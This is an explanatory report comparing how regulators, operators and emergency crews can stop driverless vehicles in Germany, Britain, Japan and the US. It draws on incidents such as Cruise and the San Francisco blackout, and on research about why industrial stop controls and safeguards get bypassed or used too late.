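Under the Act, the transport secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, which could affect every vehicle with the same driving system. Suspension or withdrawal removes the vehicles' legal permission to drive themselves but doesn't brake them, so the company then has to bring them in. Police officers and vehicle examiners can seize a vehicle in certain circumstances, such as when it appears to be running with neither a driver nor licensed oversight. The Act also provides for fines and for compliance notices, which order a company to fix a problem.

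Most of this is still waiting for regulations.

| Part of the British system | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trials with a safety driver, who may be outside the vehicle | Legal under ordinary traffic law |
| Insurer's duty to pay for accidents caused by a self-driving vehicle | In law since 2018, but of little use until vehicles qualify |
| Permits for taxi-like and bus-like services | Brought forward by the government, which planned pilots from spring 2026 |
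| Statement of safety principles | Consultation opened in June 2026 |
| Authorisation, operator licensing and sanctions | Waiting for regulations, after a call for evidence in 2025–26 |

The government has been aiming to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. The safety principles will guide decisions on whether a vehicle drives safely enough, and the Act requires them to aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is not easy to apply to a stop. A careful human driver who lost phone reception would drive on, but an automated vehicle that loses its link may have to stop because nobody can help it remotely.

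Permits for passenger services are separate from authorisation, and a service that uses trial vehicles can have one. Before granting a permit, the government must consult the emergency services and local traffic authorities that the service is likely to affect, so a fire brigade, for example, can ask what happens when a vehicle stops outside its station.

### Japan: a permit, a supervisor and a working screen

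Japan's rules on driverless services have been in force since 1 April 2023. They are part of the Road Traffic Act, which the National Police Agency oversees, and apply to "specified automated operation". The Act defines this as covering only vehicles that can immediately and automatically come to a safe stop if they develop a fault or leave the conditions they were approved for.

In Japan, an operator needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which supervises the local police, and must submit a plan covering the route, hours, equipment and staff. The commission considers whether the service would seriously obstruct other traffic and whether it would benefit local people, and it asks the mayor for an opinion. Whether anyone needs the service matters less under German and British law. Japan's approach suits ageing towns that can't find enough bus drivers, but it may be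 awkward for a company that wants to cover a whole region quickly.

The operator must appoint a supervisor, who either rides in the vehicle or watches it remotely. The remote equipment must provide clear pictures and sound from around and inside the vehicle, show where it is, and let the supervisor talk to people there. The law does not treat the supervisor as a driver or require them to have an engineering degree, but the operator must train them.

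In Japan, a remote supervisor must check that the monitoring equipment is working and, if it isn't, immediately take steps to end the automated operation. In the scenario, the roadworks would probably take the shuttle outside its approved conditions, so it would stop by itself. When the link then failed, the supervisor would have to end the operation even if the shuttle seemed to be operating safely. German law requires the vehicle itself to react to a lost link, which is more reliable because a supervisor without a link may be unable to send a stop command. But the Japanese duty covers a case that an automatic stop may miss. If the control room screen goes dark while the data connection still works, the supervisor must end the operation even though nothing has triggered the vehicle's automatic stop.

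After an accident, the Act also requires a supervisor on board to help the injured, prevent further danger and inform the police. A remote supervisor must immediately alert the fire service, which runs Japan's ambulances, send a designated member of staff to the scene and report to the police. The operator therefore needs staff close enough to reach the scene.

The commission can suspend or revoke a permit. After a serious breach or accident, the chief of the local police station can act much faster than a full procedure would allow, by provisionally suspending the permit for up to 30 days.

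### A parked bicycle in Eiheiji

The first service with such a permit began in May 2023 in Eiheiji, a town in Fukui Prefecture. Small electric carts carry passengers along about 2 kilometres of a former railway line at up to 12 km/h, and one person can supervise three of them remotely.

On 29 October 2023, a cart touched a parked bicycle at the edge of the path. Nobody was hurt, but the operator suspended the service until March 2024. The cart had not recognised the bicycle in time. Its brakes were adequate, since a cart travelling at 12 km/h and braking at 2.4 metres per second squared stops in about 2.3 metres. The remote supervisor was no substitute for earlier detection, because a cart at that speed covers 3.3 metres in a second, and a person watching three vehicles would have had to notice the bicycle well in advance.

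Although the accident was trivial, the operator had to find out why the cart had failed to detect the bicycle, which could have been a child sitting by the path. The service was suspended for more than four months. A small town can stop a service like this for a winter with little disruption, but the same suspension would be much more disruptive in a city that had given up its ordinary buses.

The Eiheiji route is good evidence that the Japanese permit system can work. It is much weaker evidence about stopping a shuttle in mixed traffic at 50 km/h, because the route is short, slow and mostly separate from other vehicles.

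### The EU and UN vehicle rules

National law determines who may run a driverless service, but many technical requirements come from international vehicle rules. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 governs the approval of driving systems in fully automated vehicles. It covers transport within a set area, journeys between fixed points and automated parking. Germany accepts approval under this regulation in place of its own operating permit, though the vehicle still needs an approved operating area.

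The EU regulation also uses the minimal risk condition, and it calls the process of reaching it a minimal risk manoeuvre. If the manufacturer's safety concept includes a "remote intervention operator", that person may help from outside the vehicle but may not drive it. The role is much like that of the German supervisor, but without the German list of qualifications. As of May 2026, EU approval was available only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year. Bitkom and the car parts maker Continental want the EU to lift that limit, since a manufacturer can hardly recover its development costs on so few vehicles.

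The United Nations is preparing a broader regulation on automated driving systems. A UN working party approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. UN regulations take effect about six months after adoption, so this one could not yet be in force in early October. The draft would require manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe, and to report on their vehicles in use. Authorities would also audit how manufacturers manage safety.

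This may eventually give Germany, Britain and Japan similar technical rules for reaching a safe stop. National traffic law would still determine who has to sit in the control room.

### Who answers for a stop that nobody made?

Suppose the shuttle fails to recognise a worker at the roadworks and drives slowly towards him. The remote supervisor could stop it but is looking at another screen, and the shuttle injures the worker.

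| | Germany | Britain, once the scheme applies | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees the vehicle | A qualified natural person | A licensed operator, which may be a company | A supervisor appointed by the permit holder |
| First place to seek compensation | The keeper and its insurer | The vehicle's insurer | Whoever runs the vehicle for their own benefit, and the insurer |
| Who can halt the service | The authorities that approved the vehicle and the area | The transport secretary | The public safety commission or, provisionally, the local police chief |

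In Germany, the keeper is liable without fault, even for a software error, because such errors count as part of the risk of running a vehicle. For automated vehicles, the legislature has doubled the liability limit for personal injury to €10 million. The supervisor is liable only for a negligent breach of duty, which the worker would have to prove. For a human driver, German law presumes fault until the driver disproves it. The supervisor also has a reasonable defence in this case because the shuttle never signalled a need to deactivate.

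The keeper's insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste warn that this often fails because software faults are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the data. A new EU product liability directive expressly treats software as a product and makes it easier for injured people to prove a defect in technically complex cases. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026.

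In Britain, the insurer would pay the worker and could then claim against whoever was responsible. The regulator would look at the self-driving entity because the vehicle drove badly, and at the operator because nobody responded. The Act does not automatically make the employee at the screen answerable for the driving. Companies commit an offence if they give false safety information or withhold it, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured. Criminal law makes sense here because a company that hides a known fault can endanger far more people than one employee's lapse of attention.

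Japan puts more of the immediate burden on the supervisor, who must personally call for help and report the accident. Failing to do so can be a crime. Whoever runs the vehicle must normally compensate the worker unless they can prove, among other things, that neither they nor a defect in the vehicle was to blame. The supervisor's duties give them a strong reason to react well after a collision but do less to prevent one, particularly if the operator has given them too many vehicles to watch.

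The worker was closest to the danger and probably saw it first. If the machine had been a conveyor, he could have pulled a cord to stop it. German law gives a stop control to the supervisor and the passengers, and it requires a way for emergency crews to shut down the driving functions after an accident. None of the three traffic laws seems to require a stop control on the outside of the vehicle for people in its path. Anyone could use such a control to trap passengers in the road, which is an argument against it, but without one the worker has to rely on the shuttle's sensors or on someone in the control room looking at the right screen.

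## How do police, firefighters and remote staff stop a robotaxi in the United States?

A robotaxi is a self-driving taxi with nobody at the wheel. If one blocks a fire station's driveway, the firefighters have no driver to talk to, and the car probably has no stop button on the outside. American rules deal with this mainly by requiring the company to answer the phone quickly.

Federal law covers the vehicle, and state law covers permission to use it on the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for new vehicles but does not approve them before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency can order a recall if it finds a dangerous defect. NHTSA does not issue operating permits for driverless cars, so it cannot stop them by suspending a permit. A state can suspend its own permit immediately, but only for roads in that state.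 *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, provides that NHTSA's regulations prevail where they conflict with California's vehicle code.

### What a firefighter can do in California

A company needs a deployment permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run robotaxis in the state, and it also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. The legislature passed Assembly Bill 1777, on driverless cars and emergencies, in 2024. The DMV adopted its new regulations on 28 April 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, lists the emergency provisions as in force from 1 July.

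Since that date, police officers, firefighters and dispatchers have had several ways to deal with a robotaxi:

- They can call a dedicated number, which the company must answer within 30 seconds. Someone standing beside the car can use its voice link instead, with the same time limit.
- They can have the company's remote staff immobilise the car, let a responder move it, or make it move as the responder directs.
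- If the car has an override system, meaning controls that let a person on the spot move it, police and firefighters must have access to it.
- They can order the company to keep its whole fleet out of an area.

A phone call is too slow to prevent a collision. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers 250 metres in 30 seconds, and the caller then has to explain which car is causing the trouble. A call is more useful once the car has stopped in a bad place. Fire crews then need it to move, which is the reverse of an emergency stop.

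Moving a stopped car can also be dangerous because someone may be standing in front of it. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires remote staff, including those in commercial services, to be able to stop a car and keep it from doing anything further in self-driving mode. During a traffic stop, they may not make the car move unless an officer directs them to. This rule is much like latching on a factory machine, except that the officer decides when the car may restart.

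Each company must also publish a First Responder Interaction Plan, formerly called a law enforcement interaction plan. It must explain how to approach the car, how to turn off self-driving mode and confirm that it is off, and how to disconnect the power. It must also cover how to get the car out of the road and where it is safe or unsafe to cut the car's body to free passengers. The company must review the plan at least once a year.

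All of this depends on a working connection, unless the car has an override. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to continuously monitor each driverless car and its communication link, and to use a redundant network. Companies must describe in their permit application what the car can do if the link fails, but the regulation does not prescribe a response. German law requires the car to reach a minimal risk condition on its own in that case.

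### Orders to leave an area

The order to keep out of an area is called an emergency geofencing message. It specifies the area, for example by address or intersection, and how long cars must stay away. The official can extend that time if the emergency continues.

Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), cars inside must exit and no others may enter, and violations can lead to restrictions or a suspension. Neither the law nor the regulations set a deadline for the last car to leave. A car blocked by a fire hose may be unable to get out, and 20 cars leaving by the same street may meet fire engines coming in.

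Officials also need to arrange to use these messages before an emergency. After an official gives notice, a company has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to supply the necessary information. A fire department that first gives notice during a wildfire may therefore not get the information in time.

### From a notice to a suspension

Before July 2026, California police had no proper way to cite a driverless car, because they write traffic tickets to drivers. An officer who sees one break a traffic rule can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent because the driving looked dangerous.

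The notice carries no fine. Land Line, a truckers' magazine, reported that critics complained that AB 1777 does not specify what happens to a company that receives a notice. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC7 News in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that even a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company. He considers what happens afterwards more important, because the DMV can demand data about the incident and, if it finds a problem, restrict the company's permit.

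Those restrictions can reduce the number of cars, their area or their hours, or require a person in each car. This gives the DMV an option between a warning and a complete shutdown. For example, it could limit a fleet to the number of cars that the company's remote staff can handle.

The DMV normally has to give 30 days' notice before it suspends a permit. It can act immediately if a company has misrepresented safety information or if continued operation poses an "imminent hazard", which means a substantial likelihood that someone will suffer a severe injury, or that a severe injury will get worse, before the DMV can finish investigating. The company can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the suspension stays in force in the meantime.

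The previous regulations allowed an immediate suspension if the cars were "not safe for the public's operation", a vaguer test that the DMV had used against Cruise.

### Cruise, October 2023

Cruise was a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

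Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the car's software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which it was designed to move the car out of traffic. A side camera had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not recognise that she was under the car. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

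The movement probably lasted only a few seconds, so a remote assistant would hardly have had time to understand the pictures, let alone intervene. The car was right to stop at first, but nothing kept it stopped until someone cleared it to move. Pulling over is usually sensible, and California's regulations still require companies to describe how a failing car will move a safe distance from traffic where practicable. But a car should not pull over when someone may be under it.

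Cruise's dealings with regulators made things worse. The DMV said that at a meeting the next day, Cruise showed it video only up to the first stop. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to play the full video to officials, but that a poor internet connection may have kept them from seeing all of it. Cruise's staff did not tell the officials about the dragging and relied on the video to show it.

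On 24 October, the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension applied only in California, but two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars across the country.

NHTSA used its own powers. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a crash. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million penalty because its crash reports had left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

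The recall corrected the software in every affected car nationwide, but it took weeks. The DMV's suspension was quicker and did not require anyone to find the software fault first.

### Texas

Texas long took a lighter approach. A 2017 law let companies run driverless cars without a special permit if the cars were insured, could obey traffic law and met a few other conditions. The law also prevented cities from adding their own rules. A 2025 law introduced a state authorisation for commercial driverless services. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend or cancel this authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

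Texas let police ticket robotaxi companies before California did. Its law treats the owner of the driving system as the operator, so police can cite the company much as they would cite a driver. But a ticket does not move a car that is blocking the road. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on a police news website, links to footage of a Waymo car blocking an ambulance and other responders after a gunman killed three people at a bar in Austin.

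### How remote assistance works

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest American robotaxi company. Its cars sometimes need remote assistance, in which a person at a distance gives advice or confirmation while the car continues to drive itself. At a junction where the traffic lights have failed, it works roughly like this:

1. The car's software treats the dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. If the software is not sure enough that it is safe to go, the car waits and sends a request for confirmation.
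2. The request goes to a remote assistant. In California, this person must have training and certification for that type of request.
3. The assistant looks at information from the car, such as its camera pictures, and answers.
4. The software uses the answer to decide what to do, and it still does the steering and braking.

In remote driving, by contrast, a person does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating in real time. Delay matters much more here than when a car is waiting for advice, because a waiting car can usually stand still. If sending the pictures and commands takes 0.3 seconds in total, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 4 metres before the driver's reaction has any effect.

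California therefore has stricter requirements for remote drivers than for remote assistants. Remote drivers need a permit from the DMV, three years with a valid licence and a clean enough driving record. Remote assistants need a driving licence and training. Neither group needs the engineering qualification that Germany requires of its technical supervisors.

The boundary is less clear when a car has to get out of the way. According to TechYes, Waymo told the Senate that a special team could prompt a stuck car to creep forward at 2 mph for a short distance with the steering at fixed angles. The company had used this only in training. At that speed a car takes about 11 seconds to move 10 metres, a distance that would often be enough to clear a lane. This is close to driving, because the person chooses when the car moves and roughly where, but they do not steer it from moment to moment.

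### What Congress found out

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote staff. He had questioned Waymo and Tesla at a Senate hearing, where Waymo's chief safety officer revealed that some of the company's remote assistants worked in the Philippines. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published the findings on 31 March and criticised a "patchwork of safety practices" across the industry.

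Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about one for every 43 cars, as Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). About half worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in the Philippines. None of the other six companies used remote staff overseas. Waymo said its assistants only advise the car, whereas Tesla employs remote drivers for its robotaxis.

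Representative Buddy Carter objected to the overseas staff in a letter to the transportation secretary, writing that non-Americans might be influencing decisions about traffic and emergencies on American streets. Waymo replied that its staff in the Philippines are licensed drivers who speak English and have passed drug screening. Only its American crash response team could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

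Remote assistance from abroad raises a more serious concern about oversight than about distance, because an American regulator may be unable to inspect a foreign control room or question its staff after an accident. The Philippines are about 11,000 kilometres from San Francisco, so a signal in optical fibre needs at least a tenth of a second for the round trip. That delay would matter for remote driving, but it hardly matters to a car that is waiting for an answer.

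Remote assistants can also make mistakes. In one of several safety incidents involving remote staff, a Waymo car in Austin drove past a school bus that had extended its stop sign, according to a second TechYes article.

Waymo declined to tell Markey how often its cars request help per mile and called the number "not material". That is hard to accept, because nobody outside the company can tell whether one assistant for 43 cars is enough without knowing how often the cars need help and for how long. California's regulations require a company to explain how it decides on staffing but set no minimum.

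Federal rules on remote assistants do not seem to exist as of early October 2026. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the practice, and Carter made a similar request to the Transportation Department. The House passed a broad bill on automated vehicles in 2017, but it died in the Senate, and Congress does not seem to have passed one since.

### San Francisco in the dark, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark. Mobile phone networks also failed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes with their hazard lights flashing.

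Waymo said three days later that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals but had also sent a "concentrated spike" of confirmation requests. The resulting backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo then directed its fleet to pull over and park so it could return the cars to its depots in waves.

The city described a more serious event. SFCTA (2026), the San Francisco transportation authority's summary of a public hearing on 2 March, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo was running 3,000 nationwide a few months later, so the figure may count some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars in person at least 63 times. Robotaxis delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

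Waymo said the surge in requests also delayed its answers to first responders on the emergency phone line, and in one case the company took almost an hour to respond. The rules in force since July 2026 would have required an answer within 30 seconds.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars. He seems largely right. A car that waits for help when it is unsure at a dark junction is doing what its designers intended, but the company had not prepared for so many cars doing so at once.

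### Why the queue grew so quickly

An invented example shows how a well-staffed service can become overloaded. A company has 800 cars in a city, and on an ordinary day each needs 30 seconds of help once an hour. That adds up to 24,000 seconds of help an hour, or enough work for about 7 people. The company has 10 on duty, so most cars get an answer almost immediately.

If the power then fails and each car needs help 12 times an hour, the company needs 80 people by the same calculation but still has 10.

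Those 10 can answer 20 requests a minute. After each answer, a car drives for about four and a half minutes before it needs help again, so only about 90 cars are moving at any time. The other 710 are stopped, and each waits about 35 minutes for an answer. The fleet would reach this state within about five minutes of the power cut, probably before anyone could call in extra staff.

| Change to the example | Cars moving | Typical wait |
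|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 35 minutes |
| Twice as many staff | 180 | 15 minutes |
| Requests fall from 12 to 2 per car per hour | 590 | 10 minutes |

Reducing the number of requests helps far more than doubling the staff. Waymo seems to agree, since it updated its software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts, presumably so that they need less confirmation. The drawback is that the cars make more decisions without checking with remote staff.

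A company can run with few assistants as long as its cars need help at different times, but this staffing plan fails in a blackout because all the cars need help at once. A blackout can also take down the mobile network that carries their requests, and then even 80 assistants couldn't help.

The emergency line should therefore have its own staff. If firefighters' calls went into the same queue as the cars' requests, firefighters would also wait 35 minutes.

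The example also optimistically treats each car as separate. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. A remote assistant who answers requests in order might clear a car that still can't move because the one in front is waiting. Someone has to look at the whole street and decide which car should go first.

### Who should clear the road?

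San Francisco's firefighters had complained about this long before the blackout. At a state hearing in August 2023, then fire chief Jeanine Nicholson said it was not her department's job to babysit the companies' cars. City officials made the same argument at the 2026 hearing. Waymo apologised for the disruption and agreed that the city was relying too much on first responders to remove disabled cars. It said it had trained its hotline staff better and now sorted problems by urgency.

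California's new rules give firefighters access to the override and training in how to use it, which is clearly right when a car is blocking an ambulance. But a crew that can move a car in two minutes will often do so instead of waiting for the company, which could give the company less reason to pay for recovery teams. In a large emergency, moving cars also takes crews away from more urgent work.

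Missy Cummings, who studies automation at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal in *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows the need to regulate remote assistance. One simple rule would require companies to prove in a drill that they can clear their cars from a district during a blackout. California requires companies to describe how they test their incident plans. Those tests can include simulations and tabletop exercises, but the state does not require a drill of this size.

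At the hearing, Waymo would not disclose how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had for each car, or when it would have more capacity. The new regulations require commercial robotaxi companies to report every quarter on cars that got stuck, including how many minutes each car stood before a person drove it, whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle or a fire station, and whether other cars from the same company had stalled within 50 metres. The first reports cover July to September 2026.

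## Why are stop controls bypassed or used too late?

A manual stop succeeds only if someone notices the danger, understands it, decides to stop, has the authority to do so, and acts on a control that still works. If each of these five steps independently goes right 90 percent of the time, the stop succeeds only about 59 percent of the time. San Francisco's firefighters could see at once that the robotaxis were in the way, but they depended on remote staff who were already overloaded.

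### Noticing the danger

People are poor at watching for things that rarely happen. The psychologist Norman Mackworth (1948) tested this with a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, one a second. Twelve times every half hour it jumped twice as far, and the person watching had to press a key. People missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. A control room operator may wait months for a real emergency, which is probably harder than watching for Mackworth's jumps.

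Operators are more likely to miss a fault when the automation they monitor is predictable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while also catching any engine faults that an automatic system missed. They caught about 82 percent of these faults when the system's reliability varied, but only about 33 percent when it stayed constant. People whose only task was watching the engines did well either way, but most operators have other work to do.

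Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave one group a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. The group responded to 59 percent of the events for which the computer failed to prompt them, while a group with the same gauges and no computer responded to 97 percent.

Relying on automation may also weaken the skills people need to work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using image-recognition software to spot growths during colonoscopies. When working without the software, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before it was introduced. This wasn't a randomised trial, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop.

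### Understanding it: Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. About five hours later, roughly 20 tonnes of escaped hydrocarbons exploded, injuring 26 people.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that a valve that should have let liquid out of a vessel was shut, though the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in and eventually reached the flare system, where it broke a corroded pipe.

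The operators had plenty of warnings. In the last 11 minutes, two of them faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If reading and acknowledging an alarm takes five seconds, two people doing nothing else could get through 264 in that time. Engineers call this an alarm flood. In later guidance, the equipment users' association EEMUA treats fewer than 10 alarms in the ten minutes after an upset as manageable and more than 100 as excessive.

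The control panel also gave the operators no overview of the process. They could see alarms from individual vessels, but they could not easily see that more liquid was entering the unit than leaving it, and another alarm would not have helped them see it.

HSE also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The operators kept going partly because they misunderstood the situation and thought they could recover the unit, but people also hesitate to stop when they understand the danger well enough.

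### Deciding to stop

People delay stopping partly because finding the fault feels more useful than stopping, and Knight Capital's staff spent much of their 45 minutes trying to find it. Operators also hesitate because an unneeded stop is visible and can be traced to whoever ordered it, while a prevented accident goes unnoticed.

Suppose one warning in 50 is genuine, a stop costs €20,000 in lost production and an accident costs €5 million. Stopping at all 50 warnings costs €1 million and prevents the accident, so the firm should stop every time. It should still do so if only one warning in 200 were genuine.

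For the shift supervisor, 49 of the 50 stops end with engineers finding nothing wrong and managers asking why the plant was down. The fiftieth prevents an accident, but since no accident happens, that stop may look like a mistake too. A supervisor who ignores every warning has a better production record than one who stops the plant, until the accident happens. If the warning comes five times a year, the accident is ten years away on average, and the supervisor may have changed jobs by then.

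Owners face the same problem with larger sums. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Operators Assess Cullen Report's Fallout* explains that a company can fairly easily approve equipment that should return more than 20 percent a year, but finds it much harder to spend the same amount on something with no identifiable return.

Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, burned in 1988. A speaker named Rae told a National Academies workshop that its owner, Occidental, would typically have shut it down for three to six weeks that summer to test the safety valves. Rae said the company instead did the work during production because demand for oil and the platform's cash flow were so high. Piper was producing 138,000 barrels a day, worth about $2 million at roughly $15 a barrel, so a normal shutdown would have delayed some $43 million to $87 million of sales. The disaster killed 167 men, and The Chemical Engineer's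 *Piper Alpha* puts the financial losses at an estimated £2 billion.

### Having the authority: Piper Alpha, 1988

On the evening of 6 July 1988, the night shift started a pump on Piper Alpha without knowing that its safety valve had been removed for testing. Gas escaped and exploded at about 22:00.

Two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, sent gas to Piper and pumped their oil into the same export pipeline. The explosion damaged that pipeline, so the oil they pumped could flow back towards the fire. According to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, the crews on both platforms did not feel they could shut down without instructions from shore. The engineering blog moonmetrix reports that Tartan began its oil shutdown at about 22:40 and Claymore at 23:00.

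By then the fire had grown far beyond control. The gas line from Tartan burst at about 22:20 and at first released about 3 tonnes of gas a second, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin. Another gas line burst at about 22:50, and the one from Claymore burst at about 23:20.

A prompt stop might not have saved the platform. The gas lines held too much gas for anyone to empty them in time, as moonmetrix points out. Stopping the oil earlier would probably have made the fire smaller, but it is less certain that this would have kept the Tartan line from bursting, because the managers would have had only 20 minutes.

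Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, found that the managers of the connected platforms were ill-prepared for an emergency on Piper. They had also been out of contact with Piper since the first explosions. A standing rule to shut down whenever contact was lost would have worked like a dead-man device, without anyone needing permission from shore.

Many companies now have stop-work authority, a policy that lets any worker halt a job that looks dangerous. Since 2013, US law has required offshore oil and gas operators to give everyone on the installation the authority to stop work in imminent danger, without fear of reprisal.

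There is less evidence about how often workers use their authority to stop work. Ragain and colleagues (2011), consultants who surveyed about 2,600 employees, reported that people stepped in on only about two in five of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw. These were workers' own estimates, and speaking to a colleague is easier than halting a drilling rig, so the share for costly stops may well be lower. "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done" (Weber and colleagues, 2018), a study of the subject, takes its title from a worker's remark.

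The crew of Deepwater Horizon already had this authority in 2010. In a survey a few weeks before the explosion, 46 percent of participating crew members thought some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The same review rated the rig as relatively strong on safety management, which suggests such fear can exist even where the procedures look good. The crew had also misread a pressure test and believed the well was sealed, so they saw no reason to stop.

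### Acting on a control that still works

Many bypasses have good reasons behind them. On Piper Alpha, the crew had switched the fire-water pumps from automatic to manual start because the intakes could suck in divers working nearby. After the explosion, nobody managed to reach the pumps and start them.

The best-known figures on bypassing come from German metalworking firms and concern guards and interlocks more than stop buttons. An interlock is a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the guard door. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) used two questionnaires. In the general one, 940 people, mostly inspectors and safety specialists, estimated how common tampering was. In the other, inspectors examined 202 actual cases, with the machine's operator where possible.

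In *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), respondents to the general questionnaire estimated that about 37 percent of protective devices were defeated, 14 percent permanently and 23 percent temporarily. These are experts' estimates rather than counts, and safety specialists employed by the firms put the total somewhat lower, at just under a third.

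Defeating an interlock is often simple. Many interlocks have a metal tongue on the door that slides into a switch on the frame when the door closes. An operator can unscrew the tongue and leave it in the switch, so the machine runs as if the door were always shut. According to the full report, published by the insurers' association now called DGUV, the tampering took about 12 minutes on average, and in about 90 percent of cases the operator could undo it quickly, for example before an inspection.

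In an invented example, a machine jams 20 times a shift. With the interlock working, clearing a jam takes 90 seconds, because the operator has to stop the machine, open the door, close it and restart. With the interlock defeated, it takes 15 seconds. The operator saves 25 minutes a shift, and after ten jams has recovered the 12 minutes that the tampering took.

On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the machines whose safeguards had been defeated for automatic running or for setting up, there was no safe way to do the job without tampering. Operators often said that the guard slowed them down or blocked their view of the work. Fifty-eight percent of the machines dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment was not the main cause. In about a tenth of the cases, the manufacturer's service staff had shown the firm how to defeat the safeguard.

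In 69 percent of the cases where someone defeated a device for a particular task, nobody restored it for automatic running. Inspectors rated the danger at 4.2 on average and operators at 2.5, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). Working beside a defeated guard every day without an accident makes doing so seem safe.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a later survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals, on similar questions.

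| | 2006 report | 2020–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the estimate | Protective devices in metalworking | Machines in many industries |
| Permanently defeated | 14 percent | 10 percent |
| Temporarily defeated | 23 percent | 17.2 percent |
| Total | 37 percent | 27.2 percent |

The two surveys can't show whether metalworking has improved. The figure fell from 37 to 27 percent, but the later survey counted machines instead of devices and included industries where tampering is less common. For wood and metal firms alone, the later figure was 39.6 percent of machines. Of the later respondents, 57 percent thought that tampering had declined over the past decade.

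EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany from defeated safeguards. In Britain, managers and operators said that defeating interlocks on computer-controlled machine tools was the norm, though HSE warned that the research was small in scale and its findings might not apply more widely.

### What helps, and how good is the evidence?

Removing the reason to tamper is probably the best-supported remedy. In DGUV's later survey, 45 percent of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, but only 15 percent said so of devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less. A manufacturer can also add a setting mode in which the machine moves slowly with the door open, and only while the operator holds a button. People most often defeated safeguards during fault-finding, so designers should start with that task.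 Before ordering a machine, a buyer could use a DGUV matrix to assess how strong the incentive to bypass a device is.

An automatic trip works without anyone having to notice a problem, decide to act or ask permission. Citigroup's trader, for example, could dismiss the soft warnings but not the hard blocks. After Piper Alpha, Britain required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines connected to offshore platforms. But frequent false trips give people a reason to bypass the system, and a trip that rarely fails makes people less watchful, as in the engine-monitoring experiment.

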